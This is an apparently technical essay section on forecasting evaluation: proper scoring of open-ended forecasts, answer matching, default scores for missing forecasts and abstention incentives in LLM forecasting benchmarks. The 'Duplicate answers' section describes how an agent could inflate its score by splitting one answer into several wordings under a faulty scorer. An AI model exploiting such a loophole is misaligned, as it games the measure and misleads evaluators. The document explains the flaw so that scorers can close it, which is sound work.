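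A score of 0.2 on this scale is not equivalent to a 20% skill score against the base rate or a market price, because on some questions the empty report is very easy to beat. Once only two teams could win the Super Bowl, someone who knew only their names was guaranteed a score of 0.5 by giving each 50%. More generally, dividing the probability evenly among K known candidates scores 1/K, if one of them wins and the scorer allows that many names. The same forecast would have a skill score of 0 against a uniform forecast.

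The average therefore depends heavily on how predictable the questions are, as it does for any Brier score. FutureSim's questions were hard. In a comparison of one run from each of the top four models, all four gave the correct answer the highest probability at the end on only 33 of the 330 questions, and none of them did on 229. On questions like these, even a forecaster with good judgment may average only a little above zero.

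### Why honest probabilities still score best

The earlier proof for listed outcomes relied on the forecaster's probabilities adding up to 1. Goel and colleagues prove that the open-ended score is strictly proper without this requirement.

Suppose the forecaster names a fixed set of answers, believes they have probabilities q₁, …, q_k and reports p₁, …, p_k. The forecaster also believes there is a probability r that none of them is right, so the beliefs and r add up to 1. With probability q_i the score is 2p_i − ‖p‖², and with probability r it is −‖p‖². The term −‖p‖² appears in every case, so the expected score is

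2(p₁q₁ + … + p_kq_k) − ‖p‖²

Adding and subtracting ‖q‖², the sum of the squared beliefs, turns this into

‖q‖² − ‖p − q‖²

As with listed outcomes, the report affects only the squared gaps, so honesty gives the best expected score. The probability r no longer appears, so the forecaster does not need to know who the unnamed candidates are or how likely each one is.

An honest forecaster expects a score of ‖q‖², the sum of the squares of the probabilities she gives to named answers. If she believes three named candidates have chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, with 20% left for everyone else, she expects 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If she scales the three probabilities up to add to 100%, she reports 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and her expected score falls to about 0.28.

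Language models may tend to scale their probabilities up in this way. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three answers to each question, with a confidence for each. For one set of questions, they had removed some of the passages needed to find the answer, and the model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. The confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%, but they tended to add up to 100%, even after training. On FutureSim's scale, a model whose three answers included the right one 27% of the time would average −0.15 if it gave each answer a probability of one third, and 0.02 if it gave each 9%.

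When a model gives several answers, Puri and colleagues use a different loss, the "Multi-Brier score", which averages the squared errors over only the named answers. It therefore adds no penalty for leaving out the true answer. Used alone, it would give a perfect score to three absurd answers with 0% confidence each, so they also reward the model for each right answer.

### Naming more answers

The proof assumes a fixed set of named answers, although in practice the forecaster chooses which answers to name. It still largely applies, because leaving an answer out has the same effect as naming it with zero probability. The proof also shows that zero is the best report only for an answer the forecaster considers impossible. Naming an additional answer with an honest probability of q raises the expected score by q², so a 20% candidate adds 0.04 and a 5% candidate adds 0.0025.

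Adding a name improves the score only in expectation, and it lowers the score whenever the name is wrong. If GPT 5.5 had named only Shah, at the same 34%, it would have scored 0.564 instead of 0.509. The four other names would have helped if any of those people had won.

Adding a name to an answer can raise the expected score even if its probability is somewhat wrong. If the name has a true chance q of being correct and the forecaster assigns it probability p, the expected score changes by 2pq − p², which is positive as long as p is less than twice q. For a candidate with a 10% chance, assigning 15% raises the expected score, but assigning 30% lowers it by 0.03.

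The researchers made FutureSim's questions from news articles that already contain the answer, which is usually a name or a place. An answer in which nothing happens, such as "no new appointment", is therefore rarely right, even though appointments often fail to happen on time in real life. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave probability to such answers, which lowered its score.

Goel and colleagues limited forecasters to five answers to reduce the amount of answer checking, and this lowers an honest forecaster's expected score only slightly. The forecaster should name the five likeliest answers. The expected score then falls by the sum of the squared probabilities the forecaster assigns to the omitted answers, which is at most 0.05. The reduction is largest with ten equally likely candidates, when naming all ten would have an expected score of 0.10 and naming five has 0.05. For GPT 5.5's forecast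 about Nepal, the reduction was at most about 0.012 by its own probabilities, assuming that none of the people it left out had more than Thapa's 5%.

### What a negative average means

An honest forecaster never expects a score below zero, because the expected score is a sum of squares, but can still score below zero on a single question. Someone who gives one answer 30% on each question, and is right 30% of the time, scores −0.09 on the rest. If the questions are independent, this forecaster has about a 15% chance of a negative average after ten questions, but less than a 0.1% chance after a hundred. A negative average over many questions is therefore strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were wrong.

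A negative average score also shows that the forecaster's probabilities were too high overall. Let M be the average probability given to the true answer, and S the average sum of squared probabilities. The average score is 2M − S. Multiplying every probability by the same factor λ changes it to 2λM − λ²S, which is highest when λ = M/S. If the average score is negative, M/S is less than one half, so the best factor would have cut every probability by more than half. For example, a forecaster who names one answer with 80% confidence every time and is right 30% of the time averages −0.16. Stating 40% each time would have raised the average to 0.08.

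GPT 5.5 did best in FutureSim, where the answer it rated most likely was right for 25% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 started with a negative average score but improved as news arrived. The open-weight models had negative average scores when they ran in the software their developers recommend, so an agent that never answered would have scored higher. Even GPT 5.5 was often overconfident. When its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of cases and at least 75% in 9.1%.

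In another experiment, Goel and colleagues started every agent with the weak initial forecasts of one model, Qwen3.6 Plus. No agent had reached an average score of zero by the end, although they could all see their negative scores as questions resolved. Lowering every probability to zero would have given them a score of zero on the questions still open.

An average near zero is harder to interpret because it can come from a forecaster who knows little and reports low confidence, or from one whose overconfidence offsets their knowledge. Before Chandak and colleagues trained it to forecast, Qwen3-8B got 19.3% of their validation questions right but had an average one-guess score of −0.009. The same answers with a constant confidence of 19.3% would have averaged 0.037, so the model's stated confidence lowered its score.

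Accuracy can also improve without much change in the score. When GPT 5.5 forecast each FutureSim question separately on the day before it resolved, its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% when it updated its forecasts through the simulation. The open-ended score did not improve significantly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the model dividing probability poorly among the possible answers.

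### Duplicate answers

The proof also requires the named answers to be distinct. An agent that gives 60% to a wrong answer lowers its score by 0.6² = 0.36. If it instead gives 30% each to two wordings of that answer, such as a person's full name and nickname, the penalty is only 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Five wordings at 12% each would reduce the penalty to 0.072.

Whether an agent gains from this depends on how the scorer treats duplicates when the answer is right:

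| Treatment of two wordings at 30% each | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Combine them into one answer at 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| Count one as right and the other as wrong | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Count both as separate right answers | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Combine them only if they are right | 0.84 | −0.18 |

Under the second and third treatments, splitting an answer reduces both the penalty for being wrong and the score for being right. An honest forecaster expects a lower score from splitting, although a badly overconfident one would score higher.

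The last treatment creates an incentive to cheat. A scorer could easily adopt it by accident, by comparing each answer with the truth and adding up the probabilities of those that match, but never comparing the wrong answers with one another. A forecaster who believes an answer has a 30% chance of being right expects a score of 0.09 from naming it once at 30%, but about 0.14 from naming it in two wordings at 23% each, a total of 46%. The rule therefore rewards both duplicating an answer and exaggerating its probability.

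The scorer can prevent this by combining duplicates before checking which answers are right. In FutureSim, a language model does this in a separate step, comparing each new answer with the existing ones and grouping those that mean the same thing. The proof then holds to the extent that the model groups them correctly.

Models also repeat answers when they are not exploiting a score. When Puri and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen3-8B for three answers to the questions with missing passages, its uniqueness score was about 0.75, where 1 means no repeats. They then trained it with an added reward for distinct answers, and the score rose to 1.00.

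### Deciding whether an answer is right

A scorer also has to decide whether "Balen Shah" counts as "Balendra Shah". Requiring an exact text match would reject it, so both research teams use answer matching. A second language model is given the question, the forecaster's answer and the true answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier than checking whether an answer is right without having the true one.

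Chandak and colleagues tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can check the answers. They measured how well a language model's grades agreed with the program's using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 when given the true answer, but only 0.72 without it. A much smaller model given the true answer reached 0.97. On two tests of academic knowledge, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

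For forecasting questions, Chandak and colleagues used one matching model in training and another in evaluation. The two models agreed on about 97% of responses and were right at least 95% of the time in a manual check.

The remaining errors affect some forecasters more than others. Wrongly rejecting a right answer that had probability p lowers the open-ended score by 2p, which is 1.8 points for an answer at 90% and 0.2 points for one at 10%. If a matcher had wrongly rejected the Seahawks in forecast A, the score would have dropped from 0.725 to −0.375.

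Such errors can change which forecaster ranks first. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines exact matching, which accepts only answers worded like the reference. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Every error was therefore a correct answer marked wrong, which favored whichever method had given that answer lower confidence. A looser rule, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

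Suppose two forecasters always name the same answer and are right 70% of the time. One states 70% confidence and the other 50%:

| Correct answers the matcher rejects | Score for stating 70% | Score for stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 42% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The honest forecaster ranks first as long as the matcher rejects fewer than about 14% of the correct answers. Above that rate, the underconfident forecaster ranks first, and collecting more questions does not help because the errors all bias the scores in the same direction. Based on the accuracy figures that Chandak and colleagues report, language models used as matchers should usually stay below this rate on short answers such as names. But a lower error rate would be enough to misrank forecasters whose probabilities are closer together.

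The matcher also needs a rule about how specific an answer must be. If it accepted vague answers, an agent could reply "a politician" to the question about Nepal with 100% confidence and score 1. Under FutureSim's instructions, the matcher rejects any answer vaguer than the true one but accepts a more specific one. If the recorded answer is "Florida", "Miami, Florida" counts as right, even if the event took place in Orlando. *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of question answering, instructs its matcher to reject both broader and narrower answers, so "Miami, Florida" would count as wrong.

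Accepting more specific answers can also break the proof's assumption that at most one named answer is right. Suppose the recorded answer is "Florida" and an agent gives 30% to "Miami, Florida" and 30% to "Orlando, Florida". Both match the recorded answer, but a step that combines duplicates should leave them separate because they are different places. Counting both as separate right answers would give a score of 0.02, while an agent that gave 60% to "Florida" would score 0.84. Question writers can avoid most of these cases by stating how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues include the expected answer format in every question, such as the full name of a person or the name of a country.

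## The default score for a missing forecast

An open-ended forecast that names no answers scores 0, because the formula still works when every probability is zero. A yes-or-no question has no such built-in score. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* leaves questions without a forecast out of its average, while other tests assign a default score. Depending on the default, the penalty for a missing forecast can be almost nothing or as large as the penalty for the worst possible mistake.

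### Declining to answer and failing to answer

A scoring program often cannot distinguish a deliberate abstention from an unusable forecast. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast and used a text-matching rule to find the probability in each output. The model got the same penalty whether it left out the number or did not answer at all, because the rule found nothing in either case.

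Instructions can help distinguish a choice to abstain from a failure to answer. FutureSim tells agents that abstaining scores 0 and that unanswered questions contribute nothing, so an agent may choose not to answer. Forecast-Dojo tells the model "You must commit" and asks it to express any doubt through its probabilities, so a missing forecast is a failure to follow instructions, even if the omission was deliberate.

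The test itself can also help cause unusable forecasts. In Forecast-Dojo, gpt-oss-120b could write up to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text) when it answered in a single call without tools, but only 32,768 per call when it had search tools. It produced many unusable forecasts with search tools and none without tools. The lower limit may have contributed, although Claude Opus 4.8 had the same limits and produced no unusable forecasts.

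Software can also repair a faulty output instead of replacing it. Ye and colleagues set negative probabilities to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1, so their failure rates depend on the parser (the software that reads the answers) as well as on the models.

### Three fixed defaults

Some defaults give a missing forecast the same score whichever outcome occurs. The harshest is the worst possible score, which is the score for complete certainty in a wrong outcome. The others are the score of a uniform forecast and the score of an empty report, which gives every outcome a probability of zero.

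| Default | Yes/no event, single-event form (0 to 1) | Yes/no event, sum form (0 to 2) | Four outcomes, sum form (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible score | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform forecast | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Empty report | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

All of these scores are losses, so lower is better. An empty report gives zero probability to both "yes" and "no", and its 0.50 on the single-event scale is half its sum-form score. No single probability p would score 0.50 both when the event happens and when it does not, because p leaves 1 − p for "no" and the two cannot both be zero.

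With K listed outcomes, an empty report's loss is 1/K higher than a uniform forecast's. The sum form of the Brier score is 1 − 2p_i + ‖p‖², where p_i is the probability given to the outcome that happens and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. For an empty report, p_i and ‖p‖² are both zero, so the loss is 1. A uniform forecast gives each outcome probability 1/K, so p_i is 1/K and ‖p‖² is K × 1/K², or 1/K. Its loss is therefore 1 − 2/K + 1/K = 1 − 1/K.

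The gap between the two default scores is 0.5 for two outcomes, 0.25 for four and 0.01 for a hundred. As the list of outcomes grows, the uniform forecast gives each one a smaller probability, so it becomes almost the same as an empty report. Both defaults treat the forecaster as knowing nothing, except that the uniform forecast gives credit for knowing the list. An open-ended question has no list, so the empty report is the natural default there.

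On a yes-or-no question, an empty report is a harsh default. Its sum-form loss is 1, slightly worse than the 0.98 for forecasting a 70% chance of rain on a day that stays dry.

### Why 0% is not an abstention

A forecast of 0% on a yes-or-no question is a confident "no", because the other 100% belongs to "no" even if the forecaster doesn't write that down. On the single-event scale, it scores 0 if the event does not happen and 1 if it does. But if a forecaster gives 0% to the only name in an open-ended forecast, the other 100% is not assigned to anyone.

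Software that reads a blank cell as zero would score a missing forecast as if the forecaster were certain the event would not happen. If 10% of the events in a set of questions happen, these blanks get an average Brier score of 0.10. That is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and close to the 0.09 for always giving the base rate. If the organizer rewrites every question to ask whether the event will fail to happen, the same blanks average 0.90.

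Forecast-Dojo requires separate probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it can distinguish a confident "no" (0 for "yes" and 1 for "no") from an unusable report (0 for both). Incomplete reports can still cause trouble. If a model gives 30% to one option and mentions no others, FutureSim leaves the remaining 70% unassigned. Forecast-Dojo would rescale the 30% to 100%, if its parser accepted the report.

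### Base rates and crowd forecasts

A scorer can also replace a missing forecast with one that someone might have made, such as the event's base rate. The default score then depends on whether the event happens. With a base rate of 5%, the score is 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does.

A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes. For events with a 50% base rate this is 0.25, the same as for a uniform forecast. For events with a 5% base rate it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the uniform forecast's loss. Scoring a missing forecast as uniform therefore heavily penalizes declining to forecast rare events, since even an uninformed forecaster could do well by saying that the event probably won't happen.

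The same applies to longer lists of outcomes. If four outcomes occur 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, a forecast of those rates has an average sum-form loss of 0.48, compared with 0.75 for a uniform forecast.

Finding the right rate is difficult. If the scorer assumes 20% when the true rate is 5%, the average loss rises from 0.0475 to 0.07. For a question about a particular election or court case, people may disagree about which past events to count. The scorer also has to choose the rate before the outcomes are known, or the default will contain information that no forecaster had.

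Using a crowd forecast as the default avoids the search for comparable events, because a market or forecasting platform has already produced a probability for that question. ForecastBench requires models to forecast every question and treats a missing forecast as an error by the model. On questions from prediction platforms, it replaces a missing forecast with the crowd forecast from the day the forecasts were due. On questions generated from datasets, such as economic statistics, it uses 50%. The organizers accepted that the crowd default might seem too generous, but they did not want entrants to gain an advantage by copying prices from the platforms' websites.

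The crowd default is hard to beat. Dominus compared two market prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The price on the due date, which ForecastBench uses as the default, had an average single-event score of 0.0767. The price in the entrants' prompts, which was ten days older, scored 0.0843. On average, a missing forecast therefore scores better than a forecast that repeats the price in the prompt. Since 442 of the 527 entrants did significantly worse than the due-date price, the default would improve most entrants' averages.

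ForecastBench limits the effect by listing only models that forecast at least 95% of the questions. If a model averages 0.150 on market questions and 5% of its forecasts are missing, the crowd default improves its average only to about 0.146.

The choice between 50% and the market price as the default matters most for weak forecasters. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own test models had a Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions when they did not see the price, only slightly above the 50 earned by always forecasting 50%. Replacing one of their forecasts with 50% would therefore barely change their average, whereas replacing it with the market price would give them one of the best available forecasts.

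### Gaps in a human-machine tournament

Testers sometimes use several defaults in the same competition. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that combined the forecasts of people recruited online with those of statistical models. SAGE took part in a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, from April to November 2019. The competition had 398 questions, each with two to five listed outcomes. SAGE's developers tried many methods of combining the forecasts, and each method had to submit a forecast for every open question every day. A method's score on a question was the average of its daily Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2.

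If a method missed a day, for example because of a system outage, the scorers reused its last forecast. If it had never submitted a forecast for the question, they gave it the score of a uniform forecast. On a two-outcome question that score is 0.50, which is worse than the 0.3065 that the best of SAGE's official methods averaged over all the questions.

Reusing the last forecast after an outage is reasonable because one missed day is weak evidence that the system's prediction would have changed. The uniform forecast covers cases with no earlier forecast to reuse.

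Individual participants could choose their questions and often joined late. For each day before someone's first forecast, Benjamin and colleagues entered the median score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group. On a yes-or-no question, this is essentially the score of the group's median forecast. If a question is open for ten days and the median score is 0.32 throughout, a participant who joins on the fifth day and then scores 0.08 a day averages 0.176. For the first four days, joining late neither helps nor harms this participant relative to the typical forecaster.

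About four in ten of the questions had outcomes with a natural order, such as price ranges, and the scorers used a version of the Brier score that accounts for that order. Under such a rule, the score of a uniform forecast can depend on which outcome happens. With three ordered outcomes, its ranked probability score is 0.278 if the first or last outcome happens and 0.111 if the middle one does. A scorer who wants a missing forecast to receive the same score whatever happens would have to enter a fixed score instead of a forecast.

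### Strict and soft penalties

In their 2025 paper on training a forecaster, Turtel and colleagues used two default scores for outputs with no readable probability. All of their questions were yes-or-no, and they used the single-event form of the Brier score. During training, such an output got the maximum loss of 1, which they call the "strict Brier" score. When they tested the finished model on 1,265 new questions, such an output got 0.25, the "soft Brier" score. They chose 0.25 because a guess of 50% would get that score.

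The developers used two numbers because training and testing had different goals. Training was meant to teach the model to produce a readable answer every time. The test was meant to measure how accurate the forecasts were, and a large penalty for bad formatting could have dominated the results.

In their results, the best trained version, which combined seven forecasts for each question, had a soft Brier score of 0.190, and OpenAI's o1 had 0.202. Under the strict score, a failure is about 0.8 worse than a typical forecast, so a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in failure rates would be enough to create the same 0.012 gap between two equally accurate models. Under the soft score, a failure is only about 0.06 worse, so the failure rates would have to differ by about 20 points.

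But a mild penalty also makes failures hard to see. If a share f of the forecasts is missing, the published average is

(1 − f) × U + f × D

where U is the average score of the usable forecasts and D is the average default score. A soft Brier score of 0.190 could come from a model that answered every question and averaged 0.190. It could also come from one that failed on 10% of the questions and averaged 0.183 on the rest. The strict score would be 0.190 for the first model and 0.265 for the second. Neither score alone can show whether a model forecasts badly or often fails to forecast.

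### Silence in FutureSim

FutureSim lets agents choose which questions to answer and when. All 330 questions opened when the simulation began on December 24, 2025, and each stayed open until its answer became known. Goel and colleagues average the open-ended score over all 330 questions and enter 0 wherever an agent made no prediction.

Four of the five agents made a prediction on every question. The fifth, Qwen3.6 Plus, predicted on only 36.7%, or about 121 questions. An agent that made no predictions would score zero, and Qwen3.6 Plus was one of several agents that averaged less than that.

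The default scores of 0 make Qwen3.6 Plus's forecasts look better than they were. Nearly two thirds of its scores are defaults, so its average on the questions it answered is about 2.7 times its overall average. For example, an overall average of −0.05 would mean an average of about −0.14 on the questions it answered. The two averages are the same for the other four agents.

The default for accuracy is much harsher, because Goel and colleagues count an unanswered question as wrong. An agent that answers 36.7% of the questions and gets 30% of those right has an accuracy of only 11%. Skipping a question can therefore reduce an agent's accuracy even when a forecast would have lowered its open-ended score.

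Goel and colleagues describe Qwen3.6 Plus as abstaining, but it may not have done so deliberately. It took fewer actions than any other agent. In early runs, the Qwen and DeepSeek models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, so the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update their forecasts. A forecaster who honestly reports low probabilities never expects a score below zero, so declining to answer would have given Qwen3.6 Plus no advantage. It may have skipped questions for the same reason that it didn't revise its forecasts.

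The default score also applies to the days a question is open before an agent's first forecast. In the time-weighted score, each day without a forecast contributes 0. If a question is open for 40 days and an agent holds a forecast worth 0.5 for only the last ten, the agent's time-weighted score is 0.125. SAGE's participants would instead have received the median score for the first 30 days.

Agents could choose which questions to answer, so their rankings might have reflected those choices. Goel and colleagues write that the rankings stay the same on questions that every agent answered, but they cite a narrower analysis from the separate experiment in which every agent started with Qwen3.6 Plus's forecasts. On the 46 questions where every agent later revised its forecast at least once, the rankings by accuracy and by open-ended score were the same as on all 330.

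That is some evidence that the agents' choice of which forecasts to update did not determine the rankings in that experiment, but it is of little use for judging abstention in the main runs. The 46 questions were also unusual, since scores on them rose very quickly. The researchers suggest that strong new evidence had prompted all the agents to update. The four agents that answered everything can be ranked against each other without such a check, so only the position of Qwen3.6 Plus remains uncertain.

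### How a uniform default hides failures

Forecast-Dojo replaces an unusable output with a uniform forecast over the listed options. A few outputs were missing from the records. Ye and colleagues leave these out of the average scores but include them in the failure rates.

When the models researched each question from scratch, without notes from earlier dates, their results included these:

| Model | Unusable forecasts | Average Brier score (sum form) |
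|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.49% | 0.554 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5.52% | 0.654 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 18.07% | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.45% | 0.699 |

A uniform forecast on every question would have scored 0.771, so all of these models appear to have some forecasting ability. But gpt-oss-120b's score of 0.699 does not show that almost one in five of its reports was unusable. If those failures fell on typical questions, its usable forecasts averaged about 0.68. A model that produced only gibberish would also have scored 0.771. Some models with readable answers did worse, including the small Qwen model that Ye and colleagues later trained, which averaged 0.924 before training even though their software could read every one of its forecasts.

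Failures can improve a weak model's average score. Without tools, Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.882 and failed 9.16% of the time. If the failures were on typical questions, its usable forecasts must have averaged about 0.89, so the uniform forecasts that replaced its failures scored better than its own.

The choice of default can also change the rankings. The following estimates start from the published scores and again assume that failures fell on typical questions:

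| Default in sum form | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform forecast (0.771 on average) | 0.554 | 0.564 | 0.699 |
| Empty report (1) | 0.564 | 0.565 | 0.744 |
| Worst possible score (2) | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.938 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads under the uniform default and is almost level with GPT-5.5 under the empty report. GPT-5.5 leads under the worst possible score. Its score hardly changes across the three defaults because only 0.25% of its forecasts were unusable.

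One of Ye and colleagues' main findings is that research tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. For gpt-oss-120b, the improvement depends on the default. Without tools, it scored 0.896 and had no failures. With tools, its score improved to 0.699 under the uniform default, but would have worsened to about 0.94 if each missing forecast had received the worst possible score. The tools probably improved the forecasts it produced, but it produced them much less reliably, which matters to anyone who needs an answer every time.

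A change in reliability can look like a change in judgment, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with and without memory. With memory, the model kept a notebook of its evidence and current views and received it again at the next forecast date. Its average score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, the best in the study, and its failure rate fell from 4.49% to 0.53%, or from about 143 failures to 17.

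Ye and colleagues then compared only the cases in which both settings had produced a usable forecast. The score with memory was worse by 0.0010, so the improvement had disappeared. A uniform forecast scored about 0.23 worse than the model's typical usable forecast, and about 4% of the model's forecasts went from unusable to usable. By a rough calculation, that change alone would improve the average score by about 0.009, slightly more than the published gain of 0.008.

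Memory may still have been useful to GPT-5.6 Sol, because a system that fails less often is better for most purposes. But someone reading only the two averages would conclude that the notebook had helped the model estimate probabilities. Developers might have been able to get the same gain more easily, for example by asking the model to try again after an unreadable answer.

Ye and colleagues mark the models with more than 5% unusable forecasts in their main table of results and publish every failure rate separately. A reader needs the failure rate and the default score, as well as the average, to estimate the score of the usable forecasts and see how the average would change under another default. Where the instructions permit abstention, deliberate refusals and unusable outputs need separate counts, because a better parser or a higher token limit might recover unusable outputs but would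 not change refusals.

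## When a default score makes it pay to decline

If forecasters may skip questions, the default score for skipping affects which ones they answer. A forecaster who wants the best expected score will compare the default with the loss they expect from answering. If the default is better, they have no reason to report their belief, even if the rule for scoring answers is strictly proper.

### The abstention inequality

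With listed outcomes, an honest forecaster expects a sum-form loss of 1 − ‖q‖², where ‖q‖² is the sum of the squared beliefs. Honesty already gives the lowest expected loss from answering. If a missing forecast gets a fixed loss d, declining is therefore better exactly when

1 − ‖q‖² > d

A forecaster with beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20% expects a loss of 0.62, so they should decline if the default is 0.60 and answer if it is 0.65.

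Under the uniform default, 1 − 1/K for K outcomes, declining never has a lower expected loss than answering honestly. The squared differences between the forecaster's beliefs and 1/K add up to ‖q‖² − 1/K, so ‖q‖² is at least 1/K. The expected loss from an honest answer, 1 − ‖q‖², is therefore at most 1 − 1/K. The two are equal only if the forecaster thinks all the outcomes are equally likely. Under the harsher defaults, 1 for an empty report and 2 for the worst possible score, an honest answer always has a lower expected loss than declining.

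When the default score is below the uniform score, a forecaster who is unsure enough expects a lower loss from declining than from answering. On a yes-or-no question, an honest forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is q expects a single-event loss of q(1 − q). If the default is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75, declining has the lower expected loss whenever q is between 25% and 75%.

| Default, single-event form | Default, sum form | Beliefs for which declining pays |
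|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.24 | 0.48 | Between 40% and 60% |
| 0.21 | 0.42 | Between 30% and 70% |
| 0.1875 | 0.375 | Between 25% and 75% |
| 0.09 | 0.18 | Between 10% and 90% |

Setting the default score even slightly below 0.25 makes declining the better choice on many questions. With a default of 0.24, a forecaster expects a lower loss from declining than from answering whenever their belief is between 40% and 60%. The range is this wide because the expected loss from answering hardly changes near 50%.

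A scorer who is trying to be neutral could still set a generous default. Suppose forecasters average 0.1875 over a whole tournament, and the organizer enters that number for every missing forecast. A forecaster who is 50% confident on half of the questions and 90% confident on the rest expects to average 0.17 by answering everything. Skipping the 50% questions improves that expected average to about 0.139, even though the forecaster knows nothing more.

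The same default score can be neutral on one question and favor declining on another. In the sum form, a default of 0.50 equals the score of a uniform forecast over two outcomes. On a question with four outcomes, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% expects a loss of 0.58 from reporting them, so declining gives a lower expected loss even though the forecaster has a clear favorite.

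### Entering a forecast instead of a number

A fixed default score is the same whatever happens, but a forecast substituted for a missing answer can turn out badly wrong. Suppose that when a forecaster declines to answer a yes-or-no question, the scorer enters a probability r that the forecaster knows in advance. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a loss of q(1 − q) from answering honestly and (r − q)² + q(1 − q) from declining. Declining therefore raises the expected loss by (r − q)², so it is never better than answering honestly.

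For example, always forecasting a 5% base rate gives an average loss of 0.0475 if the rate is correct. A scorer could therefore treat a declined question as a 5% forecast or give it a fixed loss of 0.0475, and the two defaults would look equally generous on average, but only the fixed loss can make declining the better choice. Suppose someone has reason to believe that a particular event has a 70% chance. They expect a loss of 0.21 if they answer. If declining counts as a 5% forecast, they expect a loss of 0.6325 from declining and should answer. If declining gives a fixed loss of 0.0475, they should decline, as should anyone whose belief is between 5% and 95%.

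If a forecaster who declines receives the score of a crowd forecast they cannot see, declining can lower their expected loss, because the crowd forecast may contain information they lack. Suppose a forecaster believes 50%, expects the crowd to say either 80% or 20% with equal chances, and trusts the crowd's forecasts to be well calibrated. An honest answer has an expected loss of 0.25, but declining has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the forecaster could see the crowd's forecast first, they would report it themselves and expect the same 0.16, so declining would have no advantage.

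In general, the expected gain from silence is the variance of the belief the forecaster would hold after seeing the crowd's number, minus the crowd's expected calibration error. In the example, that belief is 30 points above or below 50%, so the variance is 0.09, and the calibration error is zero. If the crowd's number would not change the forecaster's belief, the variance is zero and silence gains nothing. For example, a forecaster who believes 90% because of a private tip, and expects a crowd without the tip to forecast 60%, expects to lose 0.09 by staying silent.

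When an entrant doesn't answer a market question, ForecastBench fills in a market price newer than the one in the prompt, which gives entrants a small incentive to decline. By Dominus's averages, an entrant that could do no better than copy the older price would improve its score by about 0.008 for each question it skipped. It could skip only a few, though, because models must answer at least 95% of the questions to be listed.

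### Overconfident forecasters

The abstention inequality uses the loss a forecaster expects, which is too low if the forecaster is overconfident. If a forecaster assigns probability p to events that happen with frequency f, their average loss is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). With a default loss of 0.25, they would do better to abstain whenever p is further from f than 0.5 is.

| Policy for events that happen 60% of the time | Average loss, single-event form |
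|---|---|
| Say 90% | 0.33 |
| Decline, with a default of 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say 60% | 0.24 |

Correcting the probability lowers the average loss even more than declining does. The default of 0.25 is the score for saying 50%, and no constant forecast has a lower average loss than the observed frequency. Correction helps more when the forecaster knows more. For events that happen 80% of the time, saying 80% averages 0.16, while declining still scores 0.25. With a more generous default of 0.1875, however, declining would beat even the corrected forecast of 60%.

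Overconfident forecasters are unlikely to recognize on their own which questions they should skip. A forecaster who believes their own 90% forecast expects a loss of only 0.09, so they would answer even under the generous default.

### Chow's reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow analyzed when a pattern-recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should refuse to classify a case. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and c for a refusal. If the most likely label has probability b, choosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − b, so the system should refuse when b is below 1 − c. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2, the system should label a case only when the most likely label has a probability of at least 80%.

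A high confidence threshold can leave many cases for people to handle, and Hellman and Raviv (1970) derive a limit on how many in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Every refused case has an error probability above 1 minus the threshold, so the share of cases refused cannot exceed the error rate without refusals divided by 1 minus the threshold. A system that would mislabel 5% of cases if it answered them all will refuse at most half of them at a 90% threshold, provided its probabilities are correct.

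Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, gives a form of Chow's rule for any loss function, in which a forecaster declines when the expected loss reaches the penalty for declining. For the Brier score, this is the abstention inequality, except in how it treats ties. Chow's original rule uses only the probability of the most likely outcome, while the Brier version uses the probabilities of all outcomes. Beliefs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) therefore lead to the same decision under the original rule. Their expected Brier losses are 0.48 and 0.56, so with a default score of 0.50, declining gives a better expected score only for the second.

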